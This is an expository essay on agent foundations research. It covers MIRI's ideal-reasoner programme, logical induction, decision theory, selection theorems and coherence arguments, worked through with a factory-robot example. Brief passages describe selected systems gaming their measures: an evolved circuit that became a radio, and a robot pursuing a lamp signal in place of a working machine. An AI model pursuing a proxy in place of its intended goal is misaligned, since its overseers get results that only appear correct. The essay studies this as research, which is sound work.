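# From designing ideal reasoners to characterizing the agents that selection produces

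## Two questions one can ask about an agent

Agent foundations is a branch of AI research that studies, mostly with mathematics, what it takes for a system to hold beliefs, pursue goals and make decisions. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and responds with actions, including people, trading firms, bacteria and computer programs. Early researchers in the field tried to write down how an ideal agent should reason, and much of this work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California. Some later researchers start instead from agents that already perform well, because training, evolution or competition kept them and discarded others, and study what such agents must be like inside.

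*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that illustrates both questions. A maintenance robot stands in front of a faulty machine. It can attempt the repair, which requires every action in a fixed series to succeed, or it can find an engineer and report the fault. Either repairing the machine or reporting the fault counts as success.

A designer who has yet to build the robot asks what rule it should use to choose between the two courses of action. An investigator who finds the robot already working in the factory, with an excellent record and no manual, asks what must be inside it, or inside any robot with a record like that. Answering one question does not settle the other, because the right rule may be one that no working robot follows, and a successful robot may run on machinery that nobody would have recommended.

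### The factory in mathematical terms

Richens and colleagues model the robot's environment as a controlled Markov process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function P_ss′(a), which gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A state of the factory might record where the robot and the engineer are and how far the repair has got. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. The model contains no reward, so it describes what can happen in the factory without ranking the results.

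A goal is a set of desired states with a time limit, which may be now, the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. The robot's task is either to complete the repair, which is a sequence of sub-goals it must meet in order, or to alert the engineer, which is a single goal with the limit "eventually".

The robot's policy is the rule that maps its observations so far and its current goal to an action. Because the goal is an input, the same policy can serve many goals, and researchers call such an agent goal-conditioned. A policy completely specifies an agent's behaviour but leaves open the mechanism that produces it, so a printed table of instructions and a program that plans ahead can have the same policy.

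Suppose that the repair takes three steps, that each step independently has an 80 per cent chance of going right, and that the robot has enough battery either to attempt the repair or to fetch the engineer, but not both. The repair succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. If the robot would find the engineer with probability 0.8, the best policy is to fetch the engineer.

Regret measures how far a robot falls short of that best policy. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, defines a normalized version as δ = 1 − V/V*, where V is the robot's probability of success and V* is the highest probability that any policy could reach. A robot that always attempts the repair has a regret of 1 − 0.512/0.8 = 0.36. If a robot takes the worse course only some of the time, with probability w, then Nayebi's formula gives

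δ = w × (difference between the two success probabilities) / (the larger of them),

which here comes to 0.36w. A regret of at most 0.05 therefore means that the robot chooses wrongly no more than about 14 per cent of the time. Now make the courses almost equally good, 0.79 against 0.80. A robot that chose wrongly every single time would have a regret of only 0.0125. Low regret constrains a robot's choices where the choice matters, and hardly at all elsewhere.

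A world model is an estimate of the transition function whose error stays within a stated bound. For example, if a robot has a world model, one could use the information it carries to work out how likely a stuck bolt is to come loose if the robot turns it. Registering that the bolt is stuck is not enough, because that only represents the machine's current state.

### The designer's question

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) state the designer's question in general form: which available action is best, given a description of an environment, an agent within it and some set of preferences?

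Preferences are usually written as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose a machine running today is worth 1, an informed engineer is worth 0.6 because the production line stands idle until tomorrow, and failure is worth 0. Multiplying each value by its probability gives an expected utility of 0.512 for attempting the repair and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for informing the engineer. With these preferences the robot should attempt the repair, although that is less likely to succeed. The all-or-nothing goal of the previous paragraphs favored informing the engineer because it valued both successes equally.

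So the rule seems to be to work out the expected utility of each action and take the highest. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this leaves the hard parts unspecified. If the robot is a deterministic machine in a deterministic factory, it will do exactly one thing, and the rule doesn't explain what it means to calculate what would happen if it did something else. Work on the designer's question largely tries to fill such gaps. It produces a standard of good reasoning, which can be correct even if no physical robot could ever meet it.

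### The investigator's question

Nayebi asks what internal structure is *necessary* for competent action under uncertainty. Classical control theory showed that an optimal controller can work from a running estimate of the probabilities of the states it might be in, but not that a controller has to. That result is enough for a designer, who needs only one working design. The investigator needs a statement that holds for every robot with the same record, including kinds nobody has thought of.

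*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this question to a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, and extends the question to agents that must infer some hidden feature of their surroundings from their own experience. The factory robot, for example, might be unable to see whether the engineer has gone home. Researchers call this condition partial observability. It raises a question about memory that does not arise for a robot that sees everything.

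Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, divides the question of what is inside an agent into more specific ones, and calls the answer the agent's "type signature", a term from programming. What are the agent's main components, and what kind of thing is each? What passes between them, and between them and the world? How do they relate to the physical material the agent is made of? For the robot, this means asking whether it has anything that deserves to be called a goal, and whether it searches for a plan inside a world model or simply tries things out on the machine. Wentworth uses "selection theorem" for a result about which type signatures selection will favour across a broad class of environments.

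A disagreement in the comments under Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* shows how much the two attitudes differ in practice. Charlie Steiner expected people modeling an agent to choose the model's form according to what they need from it, such as the ability to compare two models' ratings of the same future. Wentworth answered that the system "is not necessarily going to play along". He compared this to a forecast with two separate peaks, for which a single best estimate can be calculated but will be misleading. Steiner then gave an example that supports Wentworth's view. A programmer may label one block of a system's parameters "world model" and another "preferences", but if training only minimizes error, the contents of the blocks need not match the labels.

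The questions are still connected. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the host Daniel Filan objected that very powerful AI might resemble an ideal agent more than it resembles the bacteria Wentworth was studying. Wentworth agreed that the ideal matters as the limiting case that real agents approach, but he looks to real agents to learn what that ideal is. If a real agent does well but does not fit the mathematics of ideal agency, he takes that as a strong hint that the mathematics is wrong. A defender of the mathematics could answer that the agent is merely imperfect, and deciding between these explanations requires an argument about how well the agent actually performs.

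The investigator's question has become practical for AI because nobody writes the inner workings of present systems by hand. Developers choose a network's general layout, its data and a measure of success, and a training algorithm then adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network does well on that measure. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the company's researchers as designing the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeated a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading laboratory now has a team whose job is to find out what its own AI is doing. Like the investigator in the factory, these teams have a capable system to study but no manual for it.

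### From selection to advice

A selection process is any procedure that generates or adjusts candidates and keeps what scores well. For example, a designer could produce a thousand slightly different controllers for the robot, test each on faulty machines, keep the ones that most often fixed the machine or told the engineer, vary those and repeat. Natural selection works on organisms in roughly this way. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, changes a single candidate in many small steps, each in a direction that improves its score. In both cases, the score depends on what the candidate does, not on whether its insides are well designed.

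Suppose the investigator knows only that the robot came out of such a process. To get from there to practical advice, the investigator needs five inferences, each of which can fail while the others hold. The first is that the surviving robot performs well, because the process favours good performers. The second is that, because it performs well, it carries certain information about the factory. The third is that this information is organized in a certain way, for example as a model that a separate planning component uses. The fourth is that this organization includes something that functions as a goal. The fifth is that a builder who knows all this can learn something from it about what to build.

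Many of the theorems that Wentworth collects do not mention selection. They show that one strategy is worse than another available strategy, and the reader adds that selection will therefore favour the better one, "all else equal". But the better strategy has to appear among the candidates, and the trials have to reveal that it is better. If a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time competes against one that succeeds 51.2 per cent of the time, with one trial each, the worse robot wins about one contest in ten, and about half of all contests end in a tie. The conditions of the trials also matter. Soares and Fallenstein recount an experiment in which Bird and Layzell set an evolutionary algorithm to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead produced a makeshift radio that used the circuit board's tracks to pick up and amplify signals from nearby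 computers. It performed well on that bench, but would have had nothing to amplify without computers nearby.

An agent that performs well may have less information than one might expect. Suppose there is also a newer machine, on which each of the three repair steps goes right 95 per cent of the time, so that the repair succeeds with probability 0.857. A robot with no regret on either machine fetches the engineer for the old one and repairs the new one. The investigator can infer that something in the robot distinguishes the machines, and that its behaviour fits a repair probability below 0.8 for the old machine and above 0.8 for the new one. More goals, with other alternatives to the repair, would narrow the range, and the theorems about world models rest on this idea. However, if the robot only ever has to bring about the right result in the next step, it need only know which action is best.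 If it must loosen a bolt with either a wrench or a pair of pliers that works half the time, it should choose the wrench whether the wrench works 90 per cent of the time or 60. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from the policy of such an agent, even an optimal one. Nayebi also points out that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test; a robot that never has to enter the east wing, for example, may know nothing about it.

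An agent may also contain information without organizing it as one would expect. The robot with two machines could run on a two-entry table that maps the old machine to "fetch" and the new machine to "repair". Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Wentworth's favourite natural example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds sugar through a simple chemical process. The cell attaches phosphate groups to a molecule on its surface when it senses sugar and removes them at a regular rate, and an adaptation mechanism returns their number to a baseline while the concentration holds steady. The number of phosphates therefore tracks whether sugar is increasing or decreasing. If it is increasing, the cell swims on, and if it is decreasing, the cell tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe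 the bacterium as keeping an internal model and making decisions, but their equations describe chemical concentrations and feedback loops, and nobody has labelled any component a model or a decision. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* addresses the open question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture.

Goals are even harder to identify, partly because they are so easy to attribute. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between repair and engineer acts exactly as if it had a utility function that rates the two equally. Richens and colleagues note that one can fit beliefs and a utility function to random policies in general, and that the fit is no evidence that the agent has learned anything. Conversely, Wentworth found that even an idealized financial market, from which no trader can extract a sure profit, need not have a utility function as a whole, because the trades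 it will accept depend on how wealth came to be distributed among its members. Even when a robot does contain something like a goal, good performance may not reveal what the goal is. If one robot aims at a working machine and another at a green lamp on the machine's control panel, both do the same things and earn the same score as long as the lamp is accurate. In a review of Wentworth's post, a reader who writes as DragonGod doubted that "agent" is even the right category for some powerful trained systems, such as language models before any further training towards a task.

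Suppose that every robot with low regret over a wide range of goals contains a world model and a goal. Then nobody will get a robot that can handle every machine in the factory but knows nothing about the factory. This doesn't help a builder choose between two training procedures that both yield competent robots, since the robots from both will contain a world model and a goal. The builder needs to know how the robots differ. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* frames its question this way, saying that the space of possible AI systems contains many safe ones and many dangerous ones, and that much of the uncertainty is about how different selection processes, such as different types of reinforcement learning, change the probability of producing a safe or a dangerous one.

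## Specifying an ideal reasoner

MIRI's researchers began by asking how to design an ideal reasoner. They stated what good reasoning requires, then looked for a mathematical object that provably meets the requirement. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented this plan with six supporting papers on subjects including idealized decision theory, logical uncertainty and self-improving machines.

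Soares and Fallenstein defend the method with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end and working backwards from the results to the best move. No computer can search this whole tree of moves, but a programmer who understands it can explain what a practical program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar foundations for intelligence in general. They argue that to trust a powerful system, one has to understand exactly what problem its designers want it to solve and why this particular system should solve it. Theorists can work on the problem now, but explaining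 why a particular system should solve it has to wait until that system exists.

### Logical induction

The method's clearest success concerns beliefs about mathematics. Suppose the factory robot has the full text of a program that computes the best repair schedule, but hasn't had time to run it. The robot is uncertain about the output, and observing the factory further won't help, because all it lacks is calculation.

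Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeyed the law would then have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

To find out what a better account would look like, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted. For example, a reasoner that cannot work out a distant digit of π should give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10 per cent. If it knows that two claims exclude each other, their probabilities should add up to no more than 100 per cent, even before it can prove or refute either. Some of the properties conflict. No computable method can both approach logically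 consistent beliefs and approach certainty in every general claim as it sees more of the claim's instances, so the team dropped the second requirement.

They then aimed for just two of the properties, that the method be computable and that nobody be able to exploit the reasoner in practice. The second comes from older arguments about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and Bruno de Finetti used the threat of one to argue that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the reasoner doesn't can take the reasoner's money, so only a reasoner who knew every theorem would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limited the bookmaker's computing time.

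In this set-up, the reasoner's probabilities are prices. Each sentence φ of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell that share. A slow deductive process adds theorems to a list. By day n, for example, the list might contain all the theorems of arithmetic that have a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, that turn the history of prices into orders to buy and sell. The trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

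Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 90 cents, the price of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" is 5 cents, and the price of Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about even numbers, is 98 cents. In an example from *Logical Induction*, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2", sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture. The net cost is

4 × $0.90 − 3 × $0.05 − 1 × $0.98 = $2.47.

The four shares will pay $4, and the three will cost the trader nothing. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 on it and ends up 53 cents ahead. If it is false, the trader is $1.53 ahead. The trader profits from the reasoner's poor arithmetic without having to know anything about the conjecture.

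A trader exploits the market only if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, so a single profit of this sort is not exploitation. The possible gains and losses are those under any assignment of true or false to sentences that simple logic cannot yet rule out from the theorems on the list. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader, meaning one that runs in polynomial time, exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, adds that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. Limiting traders to less computation gives a less capable reasoner that runs faster.

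Ten more of the 17 properties follow from this criterion. For example, suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents. As far as anyone can tell, one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold a few shares each time would gain about 5 cents a share on average, forever. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is some efficient way to predict the digits.

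Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computable reasoner can meet the criterion, by constructing one. A component called MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader whose strategy it receives as input. Its prices can be understood through an adjustment that raises the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of each it would sell, within the range from $0 to $1. If the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, a theorem of Brouwer's guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. For example, if a trader buys below 60 cents, sells above 60 cents, and orders less as the price approaches 60 cents, the adjustment leaves a price of 60 cents unchanged because the trader orders nothing there. If a trader would buy at any price, the adjustment raises the price to $1, where the share cannot make the trader a profit. MarketMaker finds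 such prices only approximately, so the trader may gain up to 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, but these gains (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on) never total more than $1.

The continuity condition also deals with a paradox about a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents the sentence is worth $1, so traders profit by buying it, and at 50 cents or more it is worth nothing, so they profit by selling it. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. A trader whose orders change gradually with the price must order nothing at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

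But the reasoner has to withstand every efficient trader, and there are infinitely many. A component called TradingFirm combines them into one large trader, adding more of them each day. Another component, Budgeter, shrinks a trader's orders whenever they could take its losses past a set limit, because one trader's unlimited losses could otherwise cancel another's gains. With these limits in place, if any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. MarketMaker sets prices so that the firm cannot exploit the market, which means that no efficient trader can either.

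The construction proves that the criterion is achievable, but it was not intended as a usable program. In it, MarketMaker tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of true and false for the sentences in play. A hundred sentences have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Many of the reasoner's good properties hold only in the limit of infinite time, and the proofs give poor bounds on how fast it approaches them. It also cannot choose what to think about, so a robot with one minute to make a decision could not direct it to the relevant question. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

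### Choosing actions and trusting successors

A reasoner with good beliefs still needs a rule for acting on them. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are two copies of one deterministic program. Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by what it would cause. Neither copy can physically affect the other, so each treats the other's choice as fixed and defects. But the copies must make the same choice, so both do worse than if the program had cooperated.

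Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best result. When two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, both compute the same function, so the best output is "cooperate". The rule also does better than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take only that box and leave a smaller sum on the table. Agents that follow the rule leave the smaller sum and collect the large one.

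The rule has the same gap that the deterministic robot exposed. It requires the agent to work out what would follow if a mathematical fact, the output of its function, were different, but does not say how. Soares and Fallenstein also ask which programs should count as copies, for example whether to include one written in another programming language or one that makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time. Logical induction did not close the gap, and Garrabrant later wrote a post entitled "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory".

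MIRI's researchers also wanted to specify how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor. The agent cannot check everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be more intelligent. It would have to argue in general terms that the successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound. In formal logic, however, a system that reasons this way about itself is inconsistent. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle. Garrabrant and colleagues partly overcame it. They proved that if a logical inductor estimates the probability of a sentence φ on the supposition that it will later give φ more than 95 per cent, its estimate will in the long run be at least 95 per cent. Their theorem uses a slightly blurred version of "more than" to avoid problems with self-referential sentences. It covers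 the inductor's own later beliefs but not those of a machine with a different design.

### What a specification is good for

Researchers can compare real systems with an ideal. Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, from 1964, considers every computable process that could be producing its observations and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No computer can run this predictor, but Cole Wyeth predicted that large language models would match it reasonably well without extra training for the purpose. In a comment on Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, he points to an experiment in which they apparently did, although he calls the connection very loose.

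A specification can also show that a problem has a solution. Before *Logical Induction*, there was some reason to doubt that the problem of handling uncertainty about mathematics had one. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no computer could even approximate it.

A failed search for a specification can still turn a vague worry into an exact question. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a machine whose task is to increase the amount of diamond in the world. Its programmers define diamond by its arrangement of atoms. If the machine then models the world with quantum physics, its model may contain nothing that plainly corresponds to an atom. The question is then what in the model should count as diamond. Soares and Fallenstein had no answer, but they stated the question precisely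 enough that a researcher could recognize one.

### Reasons for turning away

Shannon's tree was useful to chess programmers because they wrote their programs themselves and could approximate it on purpose. Developers who train a neural network do not have that control over its reasoning. An anonymous commenter on Altair's post objects that the models in agent foundations are supposed to apply regardless of the first powerful AI's architecture, algorithms and training data. The commenter quotes Soares himself as expecting the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no distinct goal inside.

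Soares and Fallenstein answer this kind of objection in their agenda. They argue that developers might well build a superintelligent system using methods they barely understand, and that anyone judging that system without a theory of the problem would have only intuition. That is a good reason to want a standard. But a person inspecting a trained network would also need to know which parts of it to compare with the standard, and the chess example doesn't show how to find them.

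Another objection is that ideal agents are larger than the worlds they reason about. In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor into AIXI, an agent that chooses its actions to maximize a reward. AIXI considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. The factory robot, by contrast, takes up space on the factory floor, drains its own battery and could drop a wrench on its own computer. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that failures critics had commonly attributed to AIXI in such situations do occur, chiefly for a version that predicts its own actions along with its observations.

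Defenders can reply that they raised this objection themselves. Soares and Fallenstein listed it as an open problem, and Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the obstacles facing an agent that is part of its world, has to fit its model of that world inside itself, and consists of parts that can change or work against one another. Logical induction was a step towards such an agent, because it is computable and assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. But a logical inductor has to simulate its traders, which takes more computing power than any one of them uses, and its guarantee does not cover an opponent with as much computing power as its own.

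Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that the ideal exists. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity for any object, but no biologist can write a short formula for an organism's fitness, which depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo granted that people who looked for simple laws were right about the planets, but he thought those who looked for similar laws of human happiness or start-up success might spend years refining elegant equations that rest on bad simplifications.

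One can accept the comparison with fitness and still want the theory. Biologists could hardly do without natural selection, even though no formula gives a rabbit's fitness. But such a theory explains a great deal in general and predicts few particulars, so it is not much use to someone who needs to be sure about one dangerous machine. Altair hopes for more and compares his field with computer science, where Alan Turing worked out what machines can compute before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. His anonymous critic replies that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, and that people remember the useful mathematics and forget the rest. Another commenter, aysja, points out that most experiments lead nowhere either. Nobody in the exchange counts how often theories or experiments succeed, so it does little to show how likely a theory of agents is to succeed.

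In a comment under the same post, Ngo writes that he now holds something very close to the view he used to doubt, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gives no argument there for the change.

### What became of the programme

In 2016 MIRI started a second research agenda, on advanced machine learning systems. To tell the two apart, it gave the 2014 agenda its present title, which includes the words "Agent Foundations". MIRI planned to pursue several directions within the new agenda at once, partly in case some of the problems proved unsolvable in practice. The older questions remained open, and *Embedded Agency* restated many of them three years later.

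Researchers elsewhere have continued the work, including Wyeth at the University of Waterloo and Hutter at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University. Altair wrote in 2025 that after more than three years he did not yet have a theory ready to test, and that he would not be surprised to need several more years. He wants to understand what agency is well enough to make testable predictions about systems that exist now or will exist soon, and he rejected the suggestion that he was working out a theory of idealized superintelligent systems.

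## Selection theorems and the rereading of coherence arguments

The search for ideal reasoners left open how to study agents that nobody designed. Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* proposed looking for theorems about the type signatures that selection favours. Such a theorem may describe the best possible agents, or most of the best ones, provided one can then argue that selection tends to produce agents like them.

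In programming, a function's "type signature" is the kinds of thing it takes in and gives out. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same signature because each takes a number and returns a number. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to Wentworth's idea, applies the term to cleaning robots. One robot's goal is to polish the floor when it is bare and strip it when it is polished, so it applies and removes polish forever. In a comment, Wentworth attributes this problem to the robot's type signature. Its goal may map each state of the room to an action, or to the state it aims for next. A better robot's goal maps each state to a number, which the robot tries to increase. If it moves only to states with higher numbers, it cannot return to an earlier state.

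Wentworth divides a type signature into three parts: representation (the components), interfaces (what passes between them and the environment) and embedding (how they relate to the physical world). A cleaning robot that outputs its decisions as sentences has the wrong interface, and would say "pick up mop" without picking it up. A robot that treats its camera image as the room itself has a faulty embedding, so a photograph of another room held in front of the lens would fool it. Treating the image as the world would work for a program that plays Pac-Man, because the screen shows the full state of the game. The type signature that selection favours therefore depends on the environment.

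A theorem usually assumes some parts of the signature and derives others. Wentworth expects most theorems in the near future to settle one narrow aspect each, and hopes that together they will rule out many possibilities. A theorem about goals may leave open whether the agent has a world model, a question he addresses by repairing an older result called the good regulator theorem. For some aspects there are observations but no theorem. For example, organisms that stay in one place do not usually develop brains. Organisms and neural networks also tend to consist of fairly separate modules, but Wentworth said on AXRP that researchers lack a good definition of modularity, which would have to include a measure of how information flows between the parts. He expects theorems based on a poor definition to prove little even with many assumptions.

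### From dominated strategies to selected agents

Wentworth's main example is the family of coherence theorems, which people in AI safety usually state as the claim that an agent that avoids certain sure losses must act as if it maximized expected utility. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, observes that philosophers use these arguments to show what rationality requires, whereas AI safety researchers use them to predict what advanced machines will be like. Wentworth's reading supplies a mechanism for the prediction. If selection removes agents that waste resources, those that remain should act as if they maximized expected utility.

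In his terms, the theorems derive a representation consisting of a utility function and a set of probabilities. The interfaces are bets, with possible outcomes specified in advance, and observations, which change the probabilities. The theorems establish very little about embedding, because they show only that the agent behaves as if it had these components.

Suppose the factory robot can carry one tool at a time, and a dispenser will swap that tool for another in exchange for 1 per cent of a full battery charge. The robot prefers pliers to a wrench, a hammer to pliers, and a wrench to a hammer, each strongly enough to give up that much charge. It starts with a wrench and a full battery. After three swaps it has the wrench again and 97 per cent of its charge, and after 33 rounds of three swaps it has the wrench and 1 per cent. This cycle of trades is called a money pump. No utility function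 fits the robot's preferences, because the wrench would need a higher utility than itself.

One strategy dominates another if it is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Keeping the wrench dominates going round the circle because the robot ends up with the same tool and more charge.

Selection won't necessarily remove this robot. If the dispenser only stocks two of the tools, the robot can never complete the circle. If the robots recharge every night and never run low, the owner may not care about the wasted charge. The owner also chooses between whole robots. If the tool-swapper repairs 90 per cent of machines and a rival with coherent preferences repairs 80 per cent, the owner will keep the tool-swapper. Dominance is judged by what the agent cares about, which may not be what the selector measures. A robot that enjoys polishing its own casing, and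 gets less polishing done than it could, follows a dominated strategy that makes no difference to the factory.

In the comments on *Selection Theorems*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, says that a coherence argument needs a further assumption, such as a money-like resource that the agent does not want for its own sake. *Understanding Selection Theorems* points out that such resources are not part of basic physics. Reproductive fitness, for example, is a useful label for living things but not a physical quantity. A better theorem would derive the resource instead of assuming it. Another reader, Thomas Kwa, concluded from Wentworth's post that any argument about coherence should ultimately be an argument about selection.

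### The Kelly criterion

With repeated betting, one can work out directly which agents will prosper. Suppose that a gambler can stake any fraction f of their wealth on an even-money bet that wins with probability 0.6. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because these multipliers compound, the long-run growth rate is the average of their logarithms:

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

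If the gambler stakes 20 per cent each time, the growth rate is about +0.020 per round. If they stake 50 per cent, it is about −0.034, so they tend to lose money even though the bet favours them. A rule that J. L. Kelly published in 1956 gives 20 per cent as the best fraction.

Two gamblers start with equal wealth and bet on the same 100 tosses of a biased coin. The cautious one stakes 20 per cent of their current wealth on each toss, and the bold one stakes 50 per cent. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the cautious gambler's wealth has grown about 7.5 times, while the bold gambler has about 3 per cent of theirs left. The cautious gambler now holds more than 99 per cent of the two gamblers' combined wealth.

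The bold gambler need not be confused. Averaged over all possible outcomes, their wealth grows by 10 per cent a round, compared with 4 per cent for the cautious gambler. But this average depends on rare lucky runs. The bold gambler finishes ahead of the cautious one only with at least 68 wins out of 100, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. A gambler who wanted only to maximize expected money would stake everything each time, which would maximize their utility function perfectly but leave them a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money after ten rounds. The gamblers who end up with most of the wealth act as if they wanted to maximize its logarithm, although the mathematics doesn't show that anyone should want that.

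The result assumes independent bets, stakes that grow and shrink with wealth, and a selection process that favours the wealthy. It also depends on both gamblers betting on the same tosses. If a million gamblers of each kind tossed their own coins, a few lucky bold gamblers would probably still hold most of the money after 100 rounds. Given enough rounds, the cautious strategy wins in this case too, but a selection process may not last that long.

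### Agents with several utility functions

Wentworth came to doubt the usual coherence theorems when he looked for the utility function of an ideal financial market. He found that such a market need not have one, because its trades depend on how wealth came to be distributed.

Suppose a market has two traders who together hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. The first always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple, and the second keeps three quarters of his in Google. If they are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trading has left the first trader with five sixths of the wealth, one Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so a utility function over those holdings would have to give the same exchange rate in both.

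In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argues that any system with internal state can lack a preference between some states. He imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. A consistent description of these preferences has to treat "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can never exchange one for the other, and so has no preference between them.

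Wentworth proposes describing such a system as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) give an example in which John and David share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both agree.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

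John and David will both swap mushroom for pepperoni. John vetoes any swap to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap away from it. No series of swaps can return the pair to a topping they gave up, because every swap they accept makes both of them better off. Pepperoni and anchovy are both Pareto-optimal: no other topping on the list would make one man better off without making the other worse off. But no single utility function describes the pair's choices. If having no preference meant assigning equal utility, anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, even though the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

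Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. A selection process that removes only agents whose choices cycle might therefore leave committees as well as agents with a single utility function. The argument covers choices between outcomes that are certain, and he left the extension to uncertain outcomes as a conjecture. The committee is a description of behaviour, so the system need not contain anything that corresponds to its members. A commenter who had searched the economics literature with a colleague reported finding no general proof that markets lack a utility function.

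*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) contains a related theorem about agents that serve several objectives. Suppose one objective discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step and another by a factor of 0.5. If they start with equal weight, then after three steps their weights are in the ratio 0.729 to 0.125, or nearly six to one. An agent that sticks to its original plan has to value the same event differently depending on when the plan began, so its reward must depend on history as well as the present state.

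### The dispute over completeness

Thornley objects that none of the theorems cited in coherence arguments proves what people claim it does. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent prefers options as if it were maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. The other two conditions concern gambles. The theorem is not about sure losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. Another result, the complete class theorem, concerns dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences.

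A defender of the usual claim therefore needs a separate money pump for each condition. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructed these in a 2022 book, but his arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so the whole case depends on it.

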